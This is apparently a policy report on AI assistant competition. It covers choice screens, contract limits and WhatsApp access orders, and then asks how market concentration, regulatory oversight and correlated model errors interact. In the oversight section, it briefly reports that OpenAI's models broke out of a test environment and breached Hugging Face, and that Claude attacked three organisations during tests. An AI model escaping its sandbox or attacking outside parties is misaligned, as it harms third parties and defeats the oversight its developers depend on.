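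The choice would also cover search, not the phone's assistant. The January draft of the plan, the CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), lists Google's own access points to search, including Chrome, the home-screen search box, Circle to Search and Google Lens. The side button and the wake word are not on the list, so they would still open the phone's default assistant.

Some less visible parts of the plan would help rivals keep the users they win. Changing Chrome's search engine takes four to six steps, and the CMA wants a single setting for the whole device. Android also doesn't let a search company see whether it is a phone's default, even when the owner has picked it. DuckDuckGo therefore can't remind people who have gone back to Google to switch again without also bothering people who still use DuckDuckGo. The January draft would give search companies this information.

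If the screen appears every year, later showings are less likely to justify the time each viewer spends on them, valued at 14p, because most people who want to switch will do so early. If only one viewer in 500 switches the third time, each switcher would have to gain £70 to make up for everyone's time, or £14 a year if they kept the new service for five years. That is well below the £149 a year at which the CMA values a preferred search engine, though nobody has measured what a better-matched assistant is worth to people.

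The screen could be worth people's time without having much effect on the market. Even if every Android device in Britain showed it, at most half a million people would switch if 1% of users did so.

Google objected to the January draft, arguing that repeated prompts would cause decision fatigue, irritation and disengagement. It offered to show redesigned screens during set-up, extend them to Pixel phones and to Chrome on iPhones and Windows, and add the single setting and the information for search companies. It said this would be equally effective and far less costly. But Google's offer is unlikely to be as effective, because it would reach people mainly when they get a new device, and only about a fifth of Britain's Android phones show a set-up screen in a given year.

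Other responses to the draft were more favourable. *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age* welcomed the "test-drive" button for trying out a service, but worried that the CMA was letting Google decide how many providers to show. PPC Land's *Britain's watchdog aims for Google's AI* reported that the consumer group Which? called better choice screens "a necessary first step".

The September version added a requirement that any service on the screen attribute publishers' content clearly and make the original easy to reach. A newspaper may lose a reader when an assistant summarises its article without a link, and a place on the screen could bring that assistant many more users. In June the CMA had already required Google to let publishers keep their work out of the AI features in its search results.

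The CMA has left Google's payments to phone makers out of the plan, and will decide what to do about them after considering the American case. It published the responses to its September proposal on 26 October and was then still analysing them (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). It expects to make a final decision by the end of the year.

### American limits on contracts

In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order a choice screen in the American search case against Google. Given the results in Europe, he doubted that one would do much for competition, and he was reluctant to have a court design Google's products. He also applied the limits on Google's contracts to Gemini, although the case was about search. Assistants had become the most promising challengers to Google Search, and he didn't want Google to use contracts to restrict their distribution as it had done with search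 engines.

The rule works through phone makers. Google's agreements with them can't be exclusive and must end within a year, so rivals can regularly offer Samsung or Motorola a better deal. If one succeeds, assistant use could change a lot, because a new default also switches people who never think about their assistant.

Google may still win most of these contests. Suppose the side button on a phone is worth $3 a year to any assistant company in subscriptions and advertising. Suppose also that Google would lose $2 a year in search advertising if the button opened a rival, because people would ask the rival things they now search for. The rival would offer at most $3, while Google could offer up to $5. Holding the contest every year doesn't change that. A rival could win if its assistant made the phone easier to sell, or if the manufacturer wanted to depend less on Google.

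The court also ordered Google to share some search data, open parts of its search index and let certain competitors show Google's results as their own (Mediaweek, *Google appeals landmark online search ruling*). Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to delay the data sharing during the appeal (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). The Justice Department has appealed too.

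Google's appeal rests partly on the argument that ChatGPT, which did not exist when the government sued in 2020, has since done so well that there is no reason to give OpenAI Google's data, as Heise's *Google fights monopoly ruling* reported. Usage figures confirm that ChatGPT became the leading assistant without this help, but they are little guide to whether a smaller company could do the same.

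The appeal also puts the limits on Gemini at risk, because they rest on the 2024 finding that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search. If the appeals court overturns that finding, the limits will probably end too.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp cases are about whether rival assistants can be on the app at all. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority began investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. In October Meta changed its terms for businesses that send messages through the app to exclude, from January 2026, companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot. The change would remove ChatGPT and Copilot, which people could until then message like any other contact.

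The Italian authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose a similar temporary order. In March Meta said it would let rival chatbots operate on WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

These orders protect something people already use, so their effect doesn't depend on anyone switching. But the fee could undo much of that effect. If Meta charged two cents a message, a person who got ten answers a day would cost a rival $6 a month, which is hard to recover from someone who uses the chatbot for free. The Commission's Android decision avoids this problem by requiring free access.

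Even if the rivals win completely, people's use of assistants might not change much. Meta AI is prominent in WhatsApp, but fewer than 1% of American assistant users have it as their main assistant. Its competitors would each be one contact among many, which will probably help them even less than being built into the app seems to have helped Meta AI. The effect could be larger in countries where people do most things through WhatsApp.

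### How the designs compare with the evidence

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) told the CMA that choice screens on their own have failed to change market conditions in Europe. But some versions did better than others. Russia's screen reached people who already had a phone. Firefox's gain on iPhones grew after Apple showed its choice screen a second time. In the Bing experiment, people were much more likely to choose the other search engine after using it for two weeks.

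| Measure | Reaches people who aren't looking for an alternative | Asks again | Lets people try a rival first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU access to Android | No | No | No |
| UK choice screen (proposed) | Yes, but many existing phones may miss out | Every year | Yes, with the test-drive |
| US contract limits | Only if a phone maker changes the default | Phone makers can reconsider every year | Only if a phone maker changes the default |
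| WhatsApp orders | No | No | No |

The British plan is closest to what has worked, but its choice screen may not reach most Android phones. If DuckDuckGo is right that 30 million of them would not show it, only between a quarter and two-fifths would. If 5% of the people who saw the screen picked a rival and kept it, Google would lose at most two percentage points of its share on Android, compared with five if every phone showed the screen.

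The test-drive could raise that 5%, depending on how many people use it. A third of those who switched to Bing for money stayed with it. If one viewer in ten took a test-drive and a third of them kept the new service, about 3% of viewers would switch, or three times the usual rate. People who volunteer for a trial may be keener than people who do it for money, which would raise the figure, but some of them would have switched anyway. The effect also depends on the length of the trial. A one-week trial would be half as long as the experiment's, and people would learn very little from a few minutes with a new assistant.

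The Commission's own order doesn't include a prompt, but the Commission could make up for that by designating Gemini and adding a choice screen for assistants. It would do best to wait until the Android functions are open to rivals, because people who tried a rival before then would be judging an assistant that couldn't yet do much of what Gemini can.

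## From the assistant chosen to the model behind it

A remedy that moves people from one assistant to another changes which model they use only if the two assistants run on different models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each run on their own developer's models. But many of the smaller assistants that might benefit from a choice screen use other companies' models, and Apple worked with Google to build the models behind its new Siri.

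### When switching assistants changes nothing underneath

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Squaring gives larger shares disproportionate weight. The index ranges from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000, for a market with a single firm.

In a hypothetical market, five assistants hold 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of use, so the HHI is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 4,150. The two smallest run on the same model as the largest, and the other two each have their own. The three models therefore hold 70, 20 and 10% of use, which gives an HHI of 5,400.

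| What happens | HHI by assistant | HHI by model |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4,150 | 5,400 |
| One point moves from the leader to the two smallest | 4,042 | 5,400 |
| Ten points move from the leader to the two smallest | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| Ten points move from the second assistant to the two smallest | 4,000 | 6,600 |
| Ten points move from the second assistant to the leader | 5,150 | 6,600 |

Google's share of search fell by less than one percentage point after choice screens in Europe and by more than ten in Russia, so the second and third rows roughly cover the range seen in search. Neither shift changes concentration in the market for models, because everyone who leaves the leading assistant keeps using the model behind it. In the fourth row, the market for assistants becomes less concentrated while the market for models becomes more concentrated.

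The last row may be the most realistic for phones. Many people whose phones came with Gemini would probably pick ChatGPT, the market leader, from a list. A choice screen for assistants could therefore give more people the assistant they want and increase concentration at both levels.

The result depends on whose models the two small assistants use. If both used their own, the ten-point shift from the leader would lower the model-level HHI from 4,150 to 3,200, just as it lowers the assistant-level HHI. If only one did, the model-level HHI would fall from 4,750 to 4,200.

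### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January (Google, 2026). Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power a new version of Siri. The companies did not disclose a price. According to TechBriefly (2026), earlier reports estimated that Apple would pay around $1 billion, and a source familiar with the agreement said it was not exclusive. Apple had tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before it picked Google.

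Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that Apple launched the new assistant, Siri AI, as a test version in US English in September and added five languages in October. People make more than 2.5 billion requests a day to Siri as a whole. Apple has not said how many people use Siri AI or how much of its work runs on Google's computers.

It is unclear how much of Siri is Google's. The headline *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* equates Apple's models with Google's. But in June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the models Google provides to its own customers, and no Google Search, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

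The technical details are consistent with both descriptions. Apple lists five models that it custom-built with Google from one common foundation. Two run on the device and two on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. The fifth and most capable, for complex reasoning and carrying out tasks, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice president, said that Apple trained the first four on its own data and refined them with outputs from Google's best Gemini models, a technique called distillation. He said the fifth model is close in quality to the best Gemini models.

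So Apple runs its own models, and a new fault in Gemini would not automatically appear in Siri. But Siri's models may have picked up some of Gemini's existing errors, and Apple may need Google again for the next generation. Someone measuring concentration would have to decide whether to count such models separately. If the third assistant in the invented market had built its model from the second's in this way, counting them separately would give an HHI of 5,400, and counting them together would give 5,800.

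*Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* (Joux, 2026) concludes that the deal puts Gemini on every smartphone, Android or iOS, though without Google's name on it. That is an overstatement, because Apple did not launch Siri AI in the EU or China. Elsewhere, a person who switches from a Galaxy to an iPhone partly to get away from Google may still end up with an assistant that learned from Gemini. *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (Olson, 2026) warns that the arrangement gives Google leverage over a competitor. The deal is reportedly not exclusive, which limits that leverage, but Apple would need much longer to replace the foundation of five models than to change a default search engine.

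Apple also planned to let people change the model without leaving Siri's menus. Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported in May that users could pick outside services for tasks such as editing text and generating images. iOS 26 already offered ChatGPT for such tasks, and MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) described how other companies could offer their services too. Apple's plan would affect the choice of model more directly than a choice screen for assistants does. But most ChatGPT subscribers seem to have kept whichever model OpenAI preselected, and iPhone owners may well do the same with Apple's.

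### Assistants that run on several models

Some search and browser companies offer an assistant without having trained a leading model of their own. The free version of DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai offers a choice of six models, three from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. A person who leaves ChatGPT for Duck.ai may therefore still be using an OpenAI model.

Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, uses models from different developers. Its free version uses Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and paying users also get Claude and DeepSeek, according to TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review*. Free users got a Llama model by default until spring 2025, when Brave introduced a mode that picks a model for each request, according to Brave's *Leo's New Automatic Mode*. That mode is now the default, so most Leo users probably couldn't name the model that answered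 them.

Microsoft has made the same change on a much larger scale. Copilot long depended on OpenAI. In the summer of 2025 Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models as well, an idea he says was "heresy" at the time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In September 2026 Microsoft announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol would both work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that either the user or Copilot would choose between them (rquickenden, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing*). Microsoft will switch Claude on by default for British Copilot users on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*).

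This kind of routing can spread use over more models without anyone changing assistant. If the leading assistant in the invented market starts sending a third of its requests to a newcomer's model, the models hold 50, 20, 20 and 10% of use, and the model-level HHI falls from 5,400 to 3,400. A choice screen that moved ten percentage points of use from the leader to the two smallest assistants left the model-level HHI at 5,400.

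The effect of Copilot's routing is smaller in practice, because only about 4% of American assistant users rely mainly on Copilot, and its three suppliers may not get equal shares of the work. Microsoft could also reverse the change whenever another model became cheaper or better. ChatGPT and Gemini, which people use far more, run on their own companies' models, and OpenAI has little reason to send a third of its customers' questions to Anthropic.

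### Open-weight models

A small company can avoid depending on a supplier by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it. The best open-weight models are now close in performance to the best closed models.

Consumer assistants use open-weight models, but mainly the smaller ones. Three of the six models on Duck.ai's free list are open-weight: Mistral Small 4, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Gemma 4 31B has only 31 billion parameters. The quality of the best open-weight models is therefore a poor guide to what Duck.ai's users get. The large assistants mostly use their own closed models. DeepSeek's assistant uses the company's own open-weight models, but few Americans rely on it.

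Cost is one reason small companies use open-weight models. DuckDuckGo gives each user an allowance, and its guide to choosing a model puts all three open-weight models in the group that uses the allowance most slowly and Claude Opus in the group that uses it fastest. But the slowest group also includes one of OpenAI's small closed models, so a model's size seems to matter at least as much as whether it is open.

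Open weights also don't guarantee a wider range of model developers. Gpt-oss comes from OpenAI and Gemma from Google, so a person who leaves Gemini for an assistant built on Gemma still gets a Google model. The difference is who runs it. Brave's *What are the differences between Leo's AI Models?* explains that Brave hosts the models itself and shares no data with their makers. Google can't take back a copy that Brave already has or raise its price.

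The two small assistants in the invented market could use open-weight models instead of the leader's. If each switched to a different developer's open model, the model-level HHI would fall from 5,400 to 4,150 before any user changed assistants, and a choice screen would then reduce it further. Whether they would switch depends on how much their users notice the difference in quality. The difference may be slight for summarising a web page, but an assistant that books travel or writes software needs a stronger model, and the strongest open ones are expensive to run.

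### Why few companies train the best models

Korinek and Vipra list computing power, talent and data as what a developer needs, which helps explain why Apple went to Google. Apple said it chose Google's technology because it was the "most capable foundation" for Apple's models. Apple could easily have afforded more than the $1 billion it reportedly pays, since it took in $114.5 billion in the quarter that ended in September. But even with that money, it evidently hadn't developed equivalent technology by the time it needed it.

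The cost of training matters more for a company without Apple's income, because a developer has to pay it however few people use the model. Suppose that training a competitive model costs $1 billion a year, and that each user brings in $5 a year after the cost of answering their questions. The developer then needs 200 million users to break even. If a billion people each used one assistant, the market could support five such developers, or two if training costs doubled. These figures are invented and leave out sales to businesses, which can support more developers. But they show why no choice screen can raise the number of competitive models very far if training keeps getting more expensive.

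Model developers can also depend on other companies for chips. Apple designs its own processors, but it trained its new models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and runs the largest of them on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. A new developer would probably have to rent chips from the same few suppliers, including Google, which is also a rival.

The evidence on data is more encouraging for newcomers. Apple says it trained its models on public, licensed and synthetic data, not on customers' private data or their interactions with its products. It apparently did not need the billions of requests Siri receives each day. But Apple could also train on Gemini's outputs, with Google's agreement. A newcomer without such an agreement would have to do without those outputs or use an open-weight model's outputs instead.

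Distribution deals can further reduce the number of competing model developers, because a contract to supply a very widely used assistant also pays for the winner's next model. When Apple chose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic missed out on that income. Users had no part in Apple's decision, but it has probably affected more people's use of models than any choice screen so far.

These limits apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. There is no shortage of less capable models. Together, Duck.ai, Leo and Copilot use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft. The models a regulator would need to spread use across eight developers already exist, but most people use assistants that run on models from only two or three of those developers.

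### Could more users pay for a new model?

In the invented market, small assistants keep their current model suppliers. A real assistant that gains users also gains income, and might eventually train its own model. If so, a choice screen that has no effect on model diversity in its first year could still increase it considerably by its fifth.

Microsoft is the best example of a distributor that became a developer. In July 2026 it was moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot* describes the MAI models as cheaper and reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called early results in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook promising, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint next. A company that already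 has hundreds of millions of customers can save money on every request it stops sending to a supplier, so it has a strong reason to develop its own model.

However, Microsoft also had one of the world's largest cloud businesses. DuckDuckGo and Brave have each run an assistant for years and still rely on other companies' models. A choice screen probably wouldn't change that. If people changed assistants on 1% of Britain's Android devices, at most half a million people would switch. If each brought a small assistant £20 a year, it would gain up to £10 million a year, roughly a hundredth of what Apple reportedly pays just to use Google's technology. Ten times as many switchers would bring in up to £100 million, which might pay for adapting an open-weight model but probably not for training a frontier one.

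Anthropic's Claude became one of the leading assistants without being the default on any major phone, and Anthropic now also earns money when Microsoft uses its models in Copilot. For a new developer, a few large customers that are free to change suppliers may be worth more than a place on a choice screen. Large distributors can finance new models through their users, but the remedies tried so far move too few people to help small distributors much.

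### Would ending payments do more?

The other objection is that choice screens are the wrong remedy to judge by. Cooper and Arnao (2026) argue in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* that Google's payments for default status are the biggest barrier its rivals face. They say Google will very likely remain the default on other companies' browsers and devices unless regulators restrict those payments. They add that the CMA's proposed choice screen covers only Google's own products, so people who search in Apple's Safari browser would never see it.

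The record supports unbundling and choice screens for assistants as products. Google lost far more of its search share in Turkey, where it could not pay for exclusivity, than in Europe, where it kept paying phone makers. Huawei's own reasons for leaving Google probably explain part of the difference.

The argument is weaker for models. Cooper and Arnao cite the Apple agreement as a sign that Google's deals for exclusive default status now extend to assistants. But under that agreement Apple reportedly pays Google, and the agreement is reportedly not exclusive, so a rule against paying for default status would not affect it. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, though AppleInsider's *Google's AI search monetization failure is costing Apple revenue* (2026) reports that this deal has become less lucrative. Banning those payments might change which search engine iPhone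 owners use, but Siri would still run on models that Apple built with Google.

Google's payments to Samsung for installing Gemini are a better target. Without them, Samsung might sell the side button to another company or choose an assistant on its merits. If it chose Claude, use would spread over more models. If it chose ChatGPT, already the most popular assistant, the result would be closer to the last row of the table, with concentration rising at both levels. If it chose a small assistant that licensed a Gemini model, Google would lose the button but still supply the answers.

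## What few or many assistants would mean for oversight

Governments have started to inspect the models behind AI assistants. Choice screens and access rules could help or hinder that work, depending partly on how much easier it is to supervise a few companies than many, and partly on whether different companies' models have different faults.

### Supervising a handful of companies

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind the big assistants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers over any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

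Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly strong powers of the Commission's AI Office. The office can demand documents about how a company trained and tested a model. If the documents leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for the source code. It can then require the company to fix a problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the last resort is to make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

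The AI Office has few people with the skills to evaluate models. Christoph reports a recommendation that it have at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. If evaluating one model takes ten people three months, a staff of 160 could evaluate 64 models a year, enough for eight developers that each release eight. A staff of 20 could evaluate only eight models, or one per developer, and every new developer would mean less scrutiny of the others.

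Assistants that run on another company's model complicate the split in oversight between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office handles general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under amendments that Christoph described in May, the AI Office would also supervise any assistant whose maker developed its model, such as ChatGPT. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Duck.ai might still use an OpenAI model, but a national authority would probably supervise the assistant.

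American oversight relies even more on there being few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have since met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee.

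The six signatories include the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In Zou's survey, 90% of American assistant users mainly relied on one of these three assistants. Microsoft did not sign, although it is moving parts of Copilot to its own models. But like Google and xAI, it has agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of its models before release (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

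Having few companies to supervise hasn't made oversight quick. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after breaking out of a test environment. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The European Commission asked both companies for details in October and was still assessing their replies in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers question whether it covers these incidents at all, a problem that doesn't depend on how many developers there are.

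The American accord is weak for different reasons. The pledges are voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

When a government deals with only a few companies, it can also settle the rules with them in private. In August 2026, American officials reviewed a model evaluation framework with the leading developers but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). Small developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, so a system designed for a few large companies may help keep their number small.

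Besides taking fewer staff to inspect, a single widely used system may make problems easier to trace. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if all employers ranked applicants with one algorithm, discrimination might be easier to find and correct, because each outcome would follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, a group could do badly because of how the algorithms interact, and no single company would be clearly responsible.

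### Whether more developers would release models too early

Competition could lead developers to test their models less, because a company that delays a release for an extra month of testing loses customers to rivals. A company with no rivals would lose almost none.

Developers seem to care a lot about short delays. A draft American order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models before release. PPC Land reported that President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, and that the version he eventually signed allows 30 days.

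That is evidence of pressure among existing companies, but it doesn't show that each new developer would add to it. The first good rival probably makes the biggest difference, because once customers have a good alternative, another one gives them little extra reason to leave. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already take users from one another. A small assistant that licenses one of their models doesn't increase the number of companies competing to train better ones.

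A monopolist's lack of hurry also has a cost, since it has less reason to fix faults that its customers can't escape.

### When most people depend on one model

Suppose every model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that a fault reaches everybody. If people are spread evenly over ten models with unrelated faults, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one model fails, but each failure reaches only a tenth of users, so the average person's risk is still 1%.

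The argument against concentration depends on whether one failure that affects every user does more harm than ten failures that each affect a tenth of them. It probably doesn't for bad cooking advice, but it probably does for assistants that send messages and make payments, because banks and support lines can help a tenth of their customers at once more easily than all of them. Attackers also gain more from finding a flaw in a model that everyone uses. But if inspectors with only one model to examine could halve its chance of a fault, the average person would be safer with one model than with ten.

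Concentration also makes it harder to shut a model down. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by imposing export controls on them. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again, according to Fortune. Far more people rely on ChatGPT than on Claude, so a similar order against ChatGPT's models would have interrupted much more work, and OpenAI would know that a government might hesitate to issue one.

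Many of those people could have used Gemini for a while, because most ChatGPT users in Zou's survey also used it. That overlap is probably smaller among people who rely mainly on ChatGPT, and Google might not have had the computing capacity to serve them all at once.

A company with a large share of users can also influence what many people read. Nearly all the visitors that websites get from AI assistants come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI could redirect most of that traffic by changing which sources it favours.

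It is harder to tell whether assistants change what people believe. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards what AI models predicted, but this could be because people got closer to the truth as events unfolded. The study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions. People who ask an assistant about a subject they don't know may be easier to influence.

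### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a shock that the algorithm handles badly, much as one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

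In a hypothetical example, two companies each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The companies choose in turn, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A human recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An AI system does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%.

If both companies use the AI system, they hire the top two people on the same list, and the good applicant gets a job 85% of the time. If each company uses its own recruiter, the first company hires the good applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second recruiter makes a fresh judgement of the two people left and picks the good one 70% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points, so the good applicant gets a job 88% of the time.

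| What the companies use | Chance that one of them hires the good applicant |
|---|---|
| The same AI system | 85% |
| Their own recruiters | 88% |
| Two equally good AI systems with unrelated errors | 93% |

Although each recruiter alone does worse than the AI system, the two do better together because the second can correct the first's mistake. Yet each company gains by using the AI system whatever the other does, so both will end up using it.

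The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. Hedden and Raghavan reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that several algorithms bring in more information, but note that one company could combine several into a single product.

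Most requests to an assistant don't involve two people competing for the same thing, so this effect matters mainly when assistants screen applicants or choose suppliers. But the last row of the table applies more widely. A second AI system is most useful as a check on the first when it makes different mistakes.

### Whether another company's model makes different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company were only slightly more likely to share a wrong answer than two from different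 companies. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often.

On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one.

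Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Developers often use models this way to check or train other models. The correlation in the table is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are always the same. The "effective number" is the number of independent judges equivalent to a group of n judges with average correlation ρ, calculated as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

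| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models (the two groups above) | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be 98% accurate by majority vote. GPT, Claude and Grok reached only 93%, so checking one against the others added very little. In the hiring example, two AI systems whose errors correlated at 0.56 would find the good applicant about 89% of the time, roughly halfway between the rates for one system and for two independent ones.

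Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent than mixing companies did. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. On the test in the table, the mixed group's vote was still slightly worse than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the mixed group did better, at 71% against 68%.

These studies may exaggerate how much models have in common, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models get every question right in the easy half of a test and miss 40% of the hard half. If their errors within the hard half are unrelated, both will be wrong on 8% of all questions. Multiplying their overall error rates of 20% would predict only 4%, because that calculation ignores differences in difficulty.

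In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both question sets that Kim and colleagues used. Allowing for question difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement between models, and in some cases reversed it. But Jo and colleagues judged difficulty only by how many models got a question wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would also make questions look hard. For the set with the best-known commercial models, they could not tell whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the agreement. In the other set, some similarity remained and matched who had made the models.

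When Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for question difficulty, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one test and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. But they measured difficulty by how the small models did, which may not separate the questions that are hard for leading models from the many others that small models miss.

The reason two assistants make the same mistake makes no difference to a person using one to check the other, but it matters more to a regulator. If models fail together because they learned from the same text, developers could train them differently. If the questions are just hard, more companies won't help until the models improve.

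Spiro reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. This is weak evidence of shared flaws, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of seven to 14 percentage points. That result is more informative, because it means changing provider would not have removed the bias.

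Some results are more favourable to variety. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, though the study's weaker models were very alike. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.35, still lower than in most of the other studies. In programming, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut failures by about two-thirds. In another, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

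The fact that two AI models come from different companies is weak evidence that they make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checking model from another developer shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than one from the same developer did. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one helped more. An auditor who uses one AI model to check another would do better to measure how much their errors overlap than to rely on their having different developers.

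All of these studies concern wrong answers. Other failures, such as an outage, a stolen password or a badly tested update, usually start inside one company, so spreading users over several companies limits how many people they affect. But the companies aren't fully separate. Apple runs its most capable Siri model in Google's cloud, and OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents with their test environments in the same summer.

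### Choice screens and access rules as safety tools

A regulator that decides which assistants may appear on a choice screen can set safety conditions for them. The CMA's plan already includes security requirements. The CMA could add an outside audit, a duty to report incidents and a statement of which model each assistant runs on.

Companies will accept such conditions only if a place on the screen is worth more than the conditions cost to meet. In the earlier British example, all the places together were worth up to £10 million a year. If ten small assistants shared that equally, each would get up to £1 million, so an audit that cost £2 million would deter most of their makers. A regulator could reduce the cost by accepting an audit that the model's developer has already paid for, and asking the assistant's maker to have only its own product audited.

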